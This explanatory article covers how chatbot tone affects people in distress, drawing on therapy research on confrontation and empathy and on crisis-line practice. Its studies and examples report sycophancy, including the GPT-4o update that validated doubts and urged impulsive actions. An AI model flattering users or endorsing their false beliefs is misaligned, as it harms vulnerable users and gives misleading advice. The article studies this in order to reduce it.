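# Blunt, confident and challenging chatbots: when they harm people in distress and when they help

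## What makes up a chatbot's tone, and how its effects are measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, but also tell them about break-ups, panic attacks and thoughts of suicide. The tone of the replies can be gentle or harsh, confident or hesitant, agreeable or challenging. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have begun to study which tones do harm and which help.

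Survey estimates of how many people bring distress to chatbots vary, partly because the questions differ. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use them for emotional support or advice. A second chart from the same survey, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), shows that this use is more common among younger adults. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Nearly two-thirds of those who had done so had told nobody. People in greater distress may be more likely to use chatbots this way. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that almost half of the severely distressed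 adults who use generative AI go to it for help.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to more than one million people a week, according to the IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*.

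A vulnerable user is a person whose distress, mental illness, youth or isolation makes a bad reply more likely to harm them. The term describes a situation as much as a type of person. In *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and use chatbots for support. They found chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. The same person can need both kinds of help in the same week. Many vulnerable users also have little access to professional care, as Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, so those who could benefit most from a chatbot are often also at the greatest risk of harm.

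### How a chatbot gets its manner of speaking

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, and at that stage it has no settled manner. Developers then shape its tone in three steps. They start by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on example replies written by people or existing models. Next, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this sequence for ChatGPT. Finally, the developer places standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation.

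A chatbot's standing instructions, or system prompt, can alone greatly change how it responds. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran one model with several system prompts and had a simulated user press it to accept wrong answers. Accuracy was 81.9% when the prompt put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special prompt, and 8.7% when the prompt put agreement first. Users can also turn ChatGPT's warmth setting up or down, as OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains.

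### The qualities that make up tone

Bluntness means saying something without softening, politeness or acknowledgement of feeling. Stated certainty is how sure a reply sounds, whether or not the model is right. Challenge means disputing what the user believes, intends or says about events, and it can come in any tone. In counselling, confrontation is a narrower and rougher form of challenge in which the counsellor tells a client directly, often forcefully, that they are wrong or in denial.

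Warmth is wording that leads a person to infer goodwill, such as empathy, friendliness and care. Deference means letting the user's view or wish stand without question. People easily confuse the two, especially when distinguishing emotional validation from belief endorsement. Emotional validation acknowledges that a feeling is real and understandable, whereas belief endorsement agrees that what the user believes is true or that what they did was right. For example, "It makes sense that you're frightened" is validation, but "You're right to be frightened of him" is endorsement because it implies that he is a threat.

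Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire that measures how sycophantic a chatbot seems to people, has separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

### One message, five replies

Suppose a user writes that they sent their sister a furious message, that she has not replied, and that she must hate them. They add, "be honest with me". Each row below changes the reply in the row above it.

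| Reply | Wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and agreeing | "I'm so sorry. This wait must be awful, and it makes sense that you're scared. Yes, she hates you. That's why she hasn't replied." | Starting point: warmth, emotional validation and belief endorsement |
| Warm and challenging | "I'm so sorry. This wait must be awful, and it makes sense that you're scared. No, you don't know that she hates you. All you know is that she hasn't replied." | Challenge replaces belief endorsement. The opening stays word for word. |
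| Blunt and challenging | "No, you don't know that she hates you. All you know is that she hasn't replied." | Warmth and validation go, which leaves the reply blunt. The challenge stays word for word. |
| Blunt and agreeing | "Yes, she hates you. That's why she hasn't replied." | Belief endorsement replaces challenge. The bluntness stays. |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this. If you are struggling, please contact a helpline." | The answer itself goes. |

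A refusal is a reply that declines to engage with what the user asked, often referring them to a helpline. This refusal neither endorses nor disputes the user's belief, so the user still holds it afterwards. Making the refusal kinder would change only its warmth.

The first four replies are all flat assertions, so they express the same certainty. Changing "she hates you" to "she may hate you" would lower that certainty without changing the rest of the tone. A reply can also defer to a belief without endorsing it. For example, a reply that stopped after "it makes sense that you're scared" would neither challenge the belief nor agree with it.

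The blunt, agreeing reply defers to the user despite its harsh wording. It probably sounds the most honest of the five, and the user asked for honesty, but the model has no more information about the sister than the user does, and her silence could have many explanations. Sycophancy can be unpleasant, since agreeing with someone's worst fear about themselves is still agreeing. The user may also believe that the sister deserved the fury, and a reply could dispute the fear while endorsing the anger.

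OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's preset personalities shows seven answers to a user who wonders whether they are overthinking because someone read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. All seven suggest that the worry goes further than the evidence. The Efficient preset's answer makes this point without reassurance: "You are assuming intent from silence." Candid's answer makes much the same point after assuring the user that the worry is only human. In these samples, the friendlier presets give warmer answers but don't agree with the user any more than the others do.

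### How far the qualities come apart in practice

The best evidence that comfort and agreement are separate comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a GPT-5.6 model answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post once with no special prompt, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored every reply for nine behaviours. These fell into three groups: soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing the user's account of causes or blame. Scores within each group tended to rise and fall together, but how soothing a reply was barely predicted whether it endorsed the user's account. The correlation between the two was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

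The friend and therapist prompts both made replies more soothing, by 0.35 and 0.48 standard deviations. The friend prompt raised endorsement by 0.21 and reduced reframing, while the therapist prompt lowered endorsement by 0.10 and increased reframing. These results cover only first replies to single posts, so they don't show what happens over a long conversation.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) study longer exchanges and score separately whether a model gives way to the user and whether it acknowledges what the user has shared. In their example, a user believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated by peers for it. A model fails if it agrees in order to soothe the user, or if it lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation. A good reply says that the earth is round and takes the humiliation seriously.

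When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic and colder. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of test conversations with a sycophantic failure fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while failures of acknowledgement rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Conversely, training a model for warmth can make it less accurate. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and acknowledgement, cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in the four models that received it and made none of them colder than before. The researchers tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so the result shows little more than that the combination is possible. Still, it suggests that firmness comes with coldness mainly when the instructions don't ask for both firmness and acknowledgement.

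Readers may not perceive the qualities of a chatbot's tone separately, even when researchers vary them separately. Naveed and Fain instructed their accuracy-first chatbot to remain respectful, but participants still rated it less respectful than the others. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated critical replies the least warm and replies that affirmed the user but kept some balance the warmest. Further agreement did not raise the rating. People apparently perceive disagreement itself as somewhat cold, so an experimenter who adds a challenge to a reply may make it seem less warm even if the kind wording is unchanged.

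Two ideas from psychology suggest why a chatbot's tone matters. The therapeutic alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. A client who takes disagreement for contempt may withdraw from the relationship and from the agreed goals and tasks. Reactance is the tendency to resist being told what to think or do, so even a correct challenge can strengthen the belief it disputes.

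Warmth, certainty and challenge are hardest to combine when a user has delusions, which are fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift. Non-collusive empathy means acknowledging the distress a delusion causes without agreeing with the delusion. OpenAI published a sample reply that does this and combines all three qualities. It responds to a user who says aircraft are stealing their thoughts by acknowledging that the user is scared, then stating flatly that no aircraft or outside force can do this.

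### Which outcomes count as evidence of benefit

Researchers who say that a tone "works" may have measured ratings of a reply, mood after one chat, later behaviour, symptoms over weeks, or self-harm. This list runs from the weakest evidence of benefit to the strongest.

A rating records an impression, often from someone who is not in distress. Mood after one chat is measured in the person who had the conversation, but relief can be brief, and the user in the example might feel better for an evening because a chatbot blamed the sister. Later behaviour, such as whether the user wrote to her again, saw a friend or made the appointment, is less easily swayed by flattery. Symptoms over weeks, measured with standard questionnaires against a comparison group, come close to what patients and doctors mean by getting better. Self-harm is the most important outcome and the hardest to study. At OpenAI's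 rate, a trial with 2,000 ordinary users would contain about three people in a given week whose chats show explicit signs of suicidal planning. Researchers mostly rely instead on clinicians' judgements of test replies, but even the clinicians OpenAI recruited agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

Studies that measure important outcomes, such as well-being, can still have weak designs. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and linked sustained companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being, through reduced contact with people. But it did not assign users to different levels of chatbot use, and people who were already becoming isolated may have used the chatbot more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) randomly assigned students to a well-being app or a control group for a semester. Loneliness fell slightly faster with the app and belonging rose slightly,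 with standardised effects of 0.03 and 0.04. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial with larger benefits, in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a chatbot than on a waiting list. Because trials like these compare a whole product with something else or with nothing, they cannot show whether a blunter or warmer version would have done better.

### Why preference is a poor stand-in for benefit

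Developers and researchers rely heavily on ratings because they are cheap and fast. But people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and they often fail to notice the agreement. Chi and colleagues asked 94 US adults to check replies for the nine behaviours. By majority vote, these lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked, or 60%, compared with 86% for soothing. They also rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The sample is small, and the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement. But the lay raters had a checklist and were reading about somebody else's troubles, advantages that a person in distress doesn't have.

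People can also be less satisfied with a chatbot without getting worse results from it. In Naveed and Fain's writing study, 198 people drafted emails with feedback from one of four versions of a chatbot. Across their studies, participants were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, yet the final emails were about equally good whichever version people had used. This doesn't show that the disliked version was better for anyone, and writing a complaint about headphones is very different from being in despair.

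When developers train a model on users' approval, any error in those ratings carries over into the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days because the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Survey answers may be unreliable for the same reason. In RAND's study, 92% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may reflect flattery.

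User ratings carry some information. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A person who feels insulted may also close the window before reading the useful part. A chatbot probably has to be tolerable to help anyone over weeks, so researchers have good reason to measure tolerability in addition to outcomes, but not as a substitute for them.

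## Confrontation and empathy in psychotherapy

Psychotherapists compared gentle and forceful ways of talking to people in distress long before chatbots existed, often following their clients for months. Most of this research is correlational, meaning that researchers ask clients how they get on with their therapist and then look at who improves. A smaller part is experimental, and most of the experiments on confrontation took place in alcohol treatment.

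### How closely alliance and empathy track recovery

The therapeutic alliance has by far the largest literature. Researchers usually measure the alliance with a questionnaire that asks clients how much they agree with statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on." *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 independent samples with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome.

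A correlation of that size means that differences in alliance account for about 8% of the differences in how patients fare. If patients were split at the midpoint on each measure, and both measures followed a bell curve, about 59% of those with a stronger alliance would have a better-than-typical outcome, compared with 41% of the rest. The association is modest but very stable. The previous version of the meta-analysis, from 2011, found the same correlation to three decimal places, and the correlation barely differs between schools of therapy.

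The link between therapeutic alliance and outcome varies by problem. Flückiger and colleagues found correlations of around 0.3 for post-traumatic stress disorder and borderline personality disorder, but only 0.14 for substance use and 0.15 for eating disorders. The link is also somewhat weaker in children and adolescents, for whom Karver and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 across 43 studies.

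Empathy correlates with client outcome about as strongly as alliance does. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of 0.28 across 82 samples and 6,138 clients. Farber and colleagues pooled 64 studies of positive regard, a therapist's liking and appreciation for the client as a person, and also found a correlation of 0.28. The three correlations can't be added together because they probably describe much the same thing; clients who find their therapist empathic tend to report a strong alliance as well.

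In their 2018 analysis, Elliott and colleagues found that ratings of how empathic the therapist seemed predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist read the client. Clients may benefit more from feeling understood than from being read accurately, although the accuracy tests may also just be worse measures. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) examined remarks in which a therapist plays back what the client has expressed. Across 43 samples, whether therapists used these reflections had virtually no relation to how well therapy worked. The researchers argue that a reflection helps only if the therapist times it well and adjusts it to the client's response. A language model can easily write "that sounds really painful", but there is little reason to think the phrase itself helps much.

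### Why the correlations leave the cause open

A good alliance may help people recover. But people who are recovering may also warm to their therapist, and people who arrive ready to change may both like their therapist and do well. *The Role of the Working Alliance in Treatment for Alcohol Problems* provides some evidence for the last possibility. Clients who were already motivated to change their drinking rated the alliance higher after the first session, when treatment had hardly begun.

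Researchers cannot ethically assign patients to a bad relationship with a therapist, so Flückiger and colleagues looked at 66 studies that reported both a raw correlation between alliance and outcome and one adjusted for factors such as how ill patients were at the start. The adjustment lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.25 to 0.22. This makes it less likely that alliance is just a by-product of having easier patients, although researchers can adjust only for what they measured.

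Following the same patients from session to session shows more clearly whether changes in the alliance come before or after changes in symptoms. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues, 2020) tracked patients over their first seven sessions, using data from 17 studies and 5,350 participants. It compared each patient with their own average, which removes stable differences between people. When a patient rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were 0.065 standard deviations below their average. When a patient arrived with symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual, they also rated the alliance 0.148 lower at the end of that session.

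The second effect looks larger, but the two aren't directly comparable because the second spans about 50 minutes and the first about a week. Both directions seem real, and both effects are small. Among patients with more severe symptoms, a good session for the alliance predicted less improvement afterwards. A better bond alone may therefore do the least for the people who most need help.

Flückiger and colleagues conclude from earlier work that therapists contribute a great deal to the alliance, and Del Re and colleagues found in 2012 that therapists who generally form stronger alliances also get better results. *Parsing the within- and between-therapist positive regard–outcome association in cognitive–behavioral therapy* (2025) points to a different pattern for positive regard, based on data from 101 adults with generalised anxiety disorder and their 19 therapists. Among patients of the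 same therapist, those who felt more warmly regarded early on worried less by the end. But therapists whose patients felt more warmly regarded on average did not have better average results, though 19 therapists are too few to rule out a difference. How a particular client experiences the therapist may matter more than how warm the therapist is with everyone.

### A randomised trial of two counselling styles

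Researchers can randomise a helper's manner, though not the relationship between helper and client. In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking*, Miller, Benefield and Tonigan (1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers, 18 women and 24 men, to three groups. Two groups immediately received a two-session "checkup" intended to motivate them to change. Counsellors used a directive, confrontational style with one of these groups and a client-centred style, which relies on listening and on the client's own view of the problem, with the other. The third group went on a waiting list.

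The same counsellors delivered both styles, as White and Miller (2007) explain in *The Use of Confrontation in Addiction Treatment*. This made it less likely that any difference reflected who the counsellors were. People who later coded the audiotapes could tell the two styles apart, so the counsellors had evidently followed the researchers' instructions.

Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks, and the reduction lasted a year. People who had the checkup immediately cut down more than people on the waiting list. So the short intervention seemed to help, and confrontation did not eliminate the benefit.

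The confrontational style produced significantly more resistance during the sessions, and clients who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. Clients in the client-centred group reduced their drinking by 69% and those in the confrontational group by 41%, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 14 people, and a trial that small could detect only a very large difference. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the style of therapy affected drinking.

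The trial's best-known finding, from the recordings, is that the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. The correlation was 0.65, which means confrontation accounted for about 42% of the variation in drinking, compared with the 8% that alliance accounts for across hundreds of studies. The figure shouldn't be taken at face value, because the trial had so few clients that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8, and because the researchers singled out this behaviour from the several they had coded. Counsellors may also have confronted hardest the clients who were drinking most or who seemed least willing to stop.

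Confrontation does seem to cause resistance. White and Miller describe a 1985 experiment in which Patterson and Forgatch had counsellors alternate between a confrontational and a supportive style within a single session. The same client resisted more when the counsellor was confrontational and less when the counsellor was supportive. It is still unclear whether this resistance causes people to go on drinking, or whether the people who resist are mainly those who would have gone on drinking anyway.

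### What happened when addiction programmes relied on confrontation

For several decades, American addiction treatment was something like a mass test of confrontation. White and Miller trace the approach to Synanon, a community for recovering addicts that Charles Dederich founded in California in 1958. Its members attacked one another's excuses in group sessions called the Game. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 treatment programmes were modelled on Synanon. At Hazelden, an influential treatment centre in Minnesota, patients sat in a "hot seat" while the group went through a list of the patient's character defects.

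Confrontational addiction treatment was based on the theory that addicts hide behind a wall of denial and that only force can break through it. White and Miller think counsellors partly caused the denial themselves. People who are accused or insulted tend to defend themselves, and a counsellor who expects denial will take the defence as proof of it. The practice also changed as it spread. In Synanon, everyone gave and received criticism within a group that offered intense support, but in professional treatment, staff confronted clients who could not confront them in return. Hazelden gave up the method and in 1985 publicly called its old sessions disrespectful and dehumanising.

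White and Miller found no clinical trial in four decades that showed confrontational counselling to be effective. A typical result was no difference. In Norway, for example, adding an intensive encounter group to the treatment of 46 inpatients did not improve their drinking six months later. Other trials went against confrontation more clearly:

- In a trial with 137 older veterans, the abstinence rate after a year was more than twice as high in a programme with empathic staff as in one that confronted patients with their failures.
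- Four times as many people dropped out of a confrontational group as out of a behavioural one.
- When staff showed patients videotapes of themselves drunk, 56% dropped out, against 10% of the control group, and everyone who had watched the tapes relapsed soon after discharge.
- Of 100 offenders in a Canadian trial, those with low self-esteem reoffended more after confrontational group therapy than after routine treatment.

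Even confrontation by people who care about the drinker has a poor record. In the Johnson intervention, relatives and friends hold a surprise meeting to tell the drinker what the drinking has done to them. In a randomised trial with 130 relatives and friends, 70% of those coached for such a meeting decided not to go through with it. About 21% of the drinkers entered treatment across this group and another in which counsellors steered relatives towards Al-Anon, a fellowship for the families of drinkers. When relatives learned behavioural methods instead, 64% of the drinkers entered treatment.

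Confrontation may fail even when it isn't harsh. Courts in the United States have sent drunk drivers to hear from people bereaved by other drunk drivers. The speakers describe their loss and present facts, without insulting the offenders. White and Miller report that attending did not change first offenders' chance of reoffending in either an observational study or a randomised trial.

White and Miller's review should be read with caution. It is a narrative account written for a counsellors' magazine, and Miller had helped create motivational interviewing, the main alternative to confrontation. Many of the trials are old and small, and a finding that confrontation was no better than the alternative is weaker than a finding that it did harm. The programmes also combined challenges to clients' beliefs with shouting, group pressure and the power to throw people out. None of the trials tested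 bluntness separately from challenge, so they can't show that plainly telling someone an unwelcome fact does harm.

Telling patients plain facts about their drinking has a decent record in alcohol treatment. *Motivation for Change and Alcoholism Treatment* (DiClemente, Bellino and Neavins, 1999) describes brief interventions in which a doctor tells a patient, for instance, that they are drinking enough to risk high blood pressure or liver damage, and advises them to cut down. In one meta-analysis, heavy drinkers who received less than an hour of such help were nearly twice as likely to cut down over the next year as those who received none. The doctor directly disputes the idea that the drinking is harmless, but doesn't accuse the patient of anything.

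### Who does well with a directive helper

Reactance is the best-studied trait that separates people who bristle at instructions from those who find them a relief. Researchers usually study it alongside directiveness, meaning how far the therapist sets the agenda and tells the client what to do. Directiveness differs from bluntness and confrontation, since a therapist can give a great deal of direction kindly.

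*Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network* summarises a meta-analysis by Beutler and colleagues of studies with 1,208 patients. Patients high in reactance tended to do better with less directive therapists, while those low in reactance tended to do better with more directive ones. Reactance by itself had no clear connection with outcome, which suggests that the match between patient and therapist matters more than the trait. Karno and Longabaugh (2005) similarly reported that, among 141 clients in alcohol treatment, highly reactant clients drank less afterwards when their therapists had been less directive.

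A gentle, open-ended style could therefore be the worse choice for people low in reactance. Someone who wants to know what to do next may get little from a helper who keeps asking how they feel. A practical focus need not make the helper seem cold. In *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction*, therapists felt more empathic when they concentrated on emotions than on solutions, but the people playing clients noticed no significant difference in empathy. Both sides reported an equally strong bond.

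Reactance doesn't explain every bad outcome with a forceful helper. The Canadian offenders who did worse had low self-esteem, which may make a person more likely to accept an attack than to fight it. Such a client could seem cooperative in the session and still end up worse off. Similarly, a user who accepts a chatbot's harsh words without protest may not have benefited from them.

A user's request for bluntness also may not show whether bluntness will help them. It could come from someone who is low in reactance and wants clear direction, or from someone who has a poor opinion of themselves and expects to hear it confirmed. Therapists can assess reactance with a questionnaire or by watching how a client responds to a small suggestion. A chatbot could similarly offer one piece of advice and see whether the user accepts it or argues.

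### How therapists challenge people without confronting them

Therapists who avoid confrontation still dispute what their clients think and do. Several well-established therapies are built around this disputing, and they differ mainly in who does it and the context in which it happens.

In motivational interviewing, the client makes most of the argument, so a highly reactant person has little to resist. DiClemente and colleagues describe a therapist who listens and paraphrases, then explores the advantages and disadvantages of changing. The therapist might show a client how their drinking compares with national figures. This challenges anyone who thinks they drink about as much as other people, but the therapist lets the client draw the conclusion. The therapist also encourages clients to voice their own reasons for changing, avoids labels such as "alcoholic", and stresses that the decision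 belongs to the client.

Cognitive behavioural therapy treats an upsetting thought as a claim that therapist and client can check together. If a client is sure that their sister's silence means she hates them, the therapist might ask what else could explain it and how the client could find out. The therapist can do this without knowing whether the sister is angry. In that respect the method suits a chatbot, which has only the user's account.

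A therapist can also challenge a client's deference. Flückiger and colleagues print part of a session in which an anxious man tells his therapist that he trusts the expert to show him the best way to get over his worries. The therapist thanks him for his trust but says they need a shared understanding of the problem. When the man dismisses his thought diary as silly, the therapist asks whether he means the diary or the thoughts in it. The man then admits that he is afraid of taking an honest look at himself. The researchers present this exchange as an example of alliance building, even though the therapist declines the client's request almost from the start.

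Marsha Linehan developed dialectical behaviour therapy for people who repeatedly harm themselves or attempt suicide. It pairs acceptance with change. A therapist may tell a client that cutting makes sense as a way to stop an unbearable feeling, and also that the client needs to stop cutting. The first statement validates the client's emotion without endorsing the cutting, and it makes the client less likely to hear the second as contempt. Therapists in this tradition also make deliberately irreverent, even blunt, remarks, but combine them with a good deal of warmth.

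Schema therapy, which Jeffrey Young developed for long-standing personality problems, traces harmful habits to needs that went unmet in childhood. Lacy (2024), in *STAT*, proposes using the therapy for addiction, on the view that drinking or drug use began as a way to escape pain. One of its techniques is empathic confrontation. A therapist using it might tell a client that alcohol once protected him from feeling unwanted and that it is now driving his family away. The therapist criticises the behaviour while giving the client a respectable reason for having started it, so the technique has little in common with the hot seat despite its name.

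Lacy cites studies in which schema therapy kept people with personality disorders in treatment longer than other therapies did. But those studies tested the whole therapy, including its imagery exercises and role-plays, so they can't show that empathic confrontation in particular caused the result. The same problem affects motivational interviewing and dialectical behaviour therapy. Their record shows that a therapy can contain a lot of challenge and still help people, but not how much of the help comes from the challenge.

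*Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* describes challenge as a delicate intervention whose effect may depend on how the therapist introduces and negotiates it. Even a careful challenge sometimes strains the alliance between therapist and client, which therapists call a rupture. The client may direct anger or complaints at the therapist, or may withdraw, for example by giving short answers and agreeing with everything. To repair a rupture, the therapist typically notices the change, asks about it, accepts some responsibility and returns to what they were working on together.

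Eubanks and colleagues pooled 11 studies with 1,318 clients and found a correlation of 0.30 between repairing ruptures and better outcomes. Unresolved ruptures may lead to poorer outcomes, according to research that Flückiger and colleagues cite. Therapists can risk a challenge partly because they will be there to deal with the reaction.

### Do the findings carry over to chatbots?

The argument for applying this research to chatbots depends on four premises:

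1. A helper's manner affects whether people get better and doesn't merely accompany it.
2. It works through what the person perceives, such as respect and agreement on goals, and doesn't require the helper to be human.
3. A chatbot's words can create those perceptions in someone in distress.
4. Confrontation by a chatbot provokes the same kind of resistance as confrontation by a counsellor.

If all four are true, a chatbot that confronts its users should do worse than one that challenges them warmly.

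The evidence that a therapist's manner matters is strongest for confrontation, where experiments show an effect on clients' resistance, and weaker for warmth. The 2025 findings on positive regard raise the possibility that warmth helps mainly through how an individual client experiences the therapist. If so, making a chatbot's default tone warmer might achieve little, because that tone is the same for every user, like a therapist's general manner. Adjusting the tone to each user could matter more.

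Research on therapy at a distance supports, up to a point, the idea that perception is enough. Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome in 23 samples of internet-based therapy, nearly the same as for in-person therapy. *Responsible Relations*, a review of text-based therapy, reports significant correlations for 8 of the 13 interventions in which researchers looked for one, and alliance predicted later outcomes in 6 of 7. Results for depression are less consistent. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* covers five studies, in which the link sometimes appears in one format but not in another.

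People can form a useful alliance without seeing a face or hearing a voice. But in much of this research, a human was reading the client's messages. In one common questionnaire item, clients rate whether the therapist is "genuinely concerned for my welfare". A client can reasonably believe this of a human therapist, but a chatbot user who agrees may mean only that the replies sound caring.

There is little doubt that chatbots can sound caring. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pools four studies in which raters judged replies written with AI to be about one standard deviation more empathic than replies from physicians alone. People also report a bond with chatbots designed for therapy. Darcy and colleagues (2021) surveyed about 36,000 users of Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, and found that within days of starting,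 users gave bond scores in the range that people report with human therapists. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made Woebot. Heinz and colleagues (2025) also found alliance ratings comparable to those for human therapists in their randomised trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot.

These scores may not measure the same thing as they do in therapy. With a human therapist, agreement on goals and tasks usually takes some negotiation, as it did with the anxious man and his diary. A deferential chatbot can reach agreement at once by accepting whatever the user proposes. It could therefore get a high alliance score for the behaviour that makes it unhelpful, and the correlation between alliance and recovery might not hold.

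The premise about resistance has the least direct support in this literature. People might mind harsh words less from a chatbot than from a counsellor, because a chatbot can't expel them from a programme or report them to a court, as staff in many addiction programmes could. Or they might mind just as much, because an insult can hurt even when it comes from something with no power over them. Experiments that vary the bluntness of a chatbot's wording test this more directly than any study of counsellors can.

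A chatbot may not need a long history with a user to affect them. In Miller, Benefield and Tonigan's study, counsellors saw their clients only twice, yet the confrontational style provoked resistance and the checkup reduced drinking. Some chatbots also now retain information from earlier conversations. But therapists who use empathic confrontation rely on knowing why a client's habit began, which a chatbot would have to guess with a new user.

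The lack of visible cues is a bigger problem, particularly for repairing the relationship after a hard remark. A therapist can see a client look away. In text, the same withdrawal may appear as "ok, thanks", which looks like agreement. A chatbot could ask how the remark came across, but it would have to ask without any visible sign that something was wrong.

A therapist also finds out the next week whether a challenge helped, and can apologise or change course if it didn't. Regularly asking clients how they are doing, and passing the answers to the therapist, reduces dropout by about 20 to 25%. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no follow-up appointment. If the user doesn't return, it can't distinguish someone who took the advice and recovered from someone who gave up.

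Finally, a chatbot user can leave at any moment, which many residents of confrontational programmes could not do. This limits how much harsh treatment the user has to endure, but once they have gone, the chatbot cannot repair any damage, and they may take the same belief to a chatbot that agrees with it. Confrontational treatment drove people out of wards and therapy groups even though leaving took some effort. Leaving a chatbot takes no effort, so a study that surveys only the users who stayed to the end of a conversation could miss most of the harm.

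## Direct questions and practical help in a suicidal crisis

Talking to a chatbot is more like calling a crisis line than visiting a therapist. The caller can hang up at any moment, the helper can't see them, and the two may never speak again. In its guidelines, the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 crisis centres in the United States, still expects helpers to ask callers directly whether they are thinking of suicide, even callers who rang about something else.

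Asking plainly about suicide is different from being blunt. A helper can ask "Are you thinking of suicide?" kindly, after a good deal of listening. The question isn't a challenge either, because it disputes nothing the caller has said. On a good call, the helper asks it without being condescending or judgmental, preaching, or challenging the caller in a negative way. *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, provides a form for people who listen in on calls to judge their quality. They record whether the helper asked about suicide in one part of the form and whether the helper did any of those other things in another.

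### Whether asking does harm

Many people, including doctors, worry that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, cite a survey of 170 German primary-care doctors, 23% of whom would not assess suicide risk in elderly depressed patients for this reason. A third of 103 general practitioners surveyed in England believed such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm.

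Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers from 2001 to 2013 that had tested whether asking about suicide increases suicidal thoughts. None reported a statistically significant increase. In the largest comparison they describe, 1,172 high-school students answered a questionnaire about suicide and 1,170 answered one without sensitive questions. Two days later, the students who had been asked about suicide were less distressed than the others.

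Asking about suicide can still upset some people. One of the 13 papers followed 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts through 764 assessment sessions. Their suicidality rose during 16.4% of the sessions and fell during 17.5%, so the average hardly changed, but 77% of the women had at least one session in which it rose. In another paper, 57% of people interviewed about their self-harm or suicidal feelings felt better afterwards. The 22% who felt worse mostly said the interview had reminded them of their difficulties or made them feel ashamed. Anyone who asks should therefore be ready to keep talking with the person after they answer.

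Later meta-analyses agree that asking is safe on average:

- DeCou and Schumann pooled 13 articles in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) and found no significant harm. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm that the assessment or treatment itself causes.)
- Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and pooled the eight that compared people who had faced the question with people who hadn't. They found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress, but called for more trials with a low risk of bias.
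- Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018), in *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, pooled 18 studies. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower.

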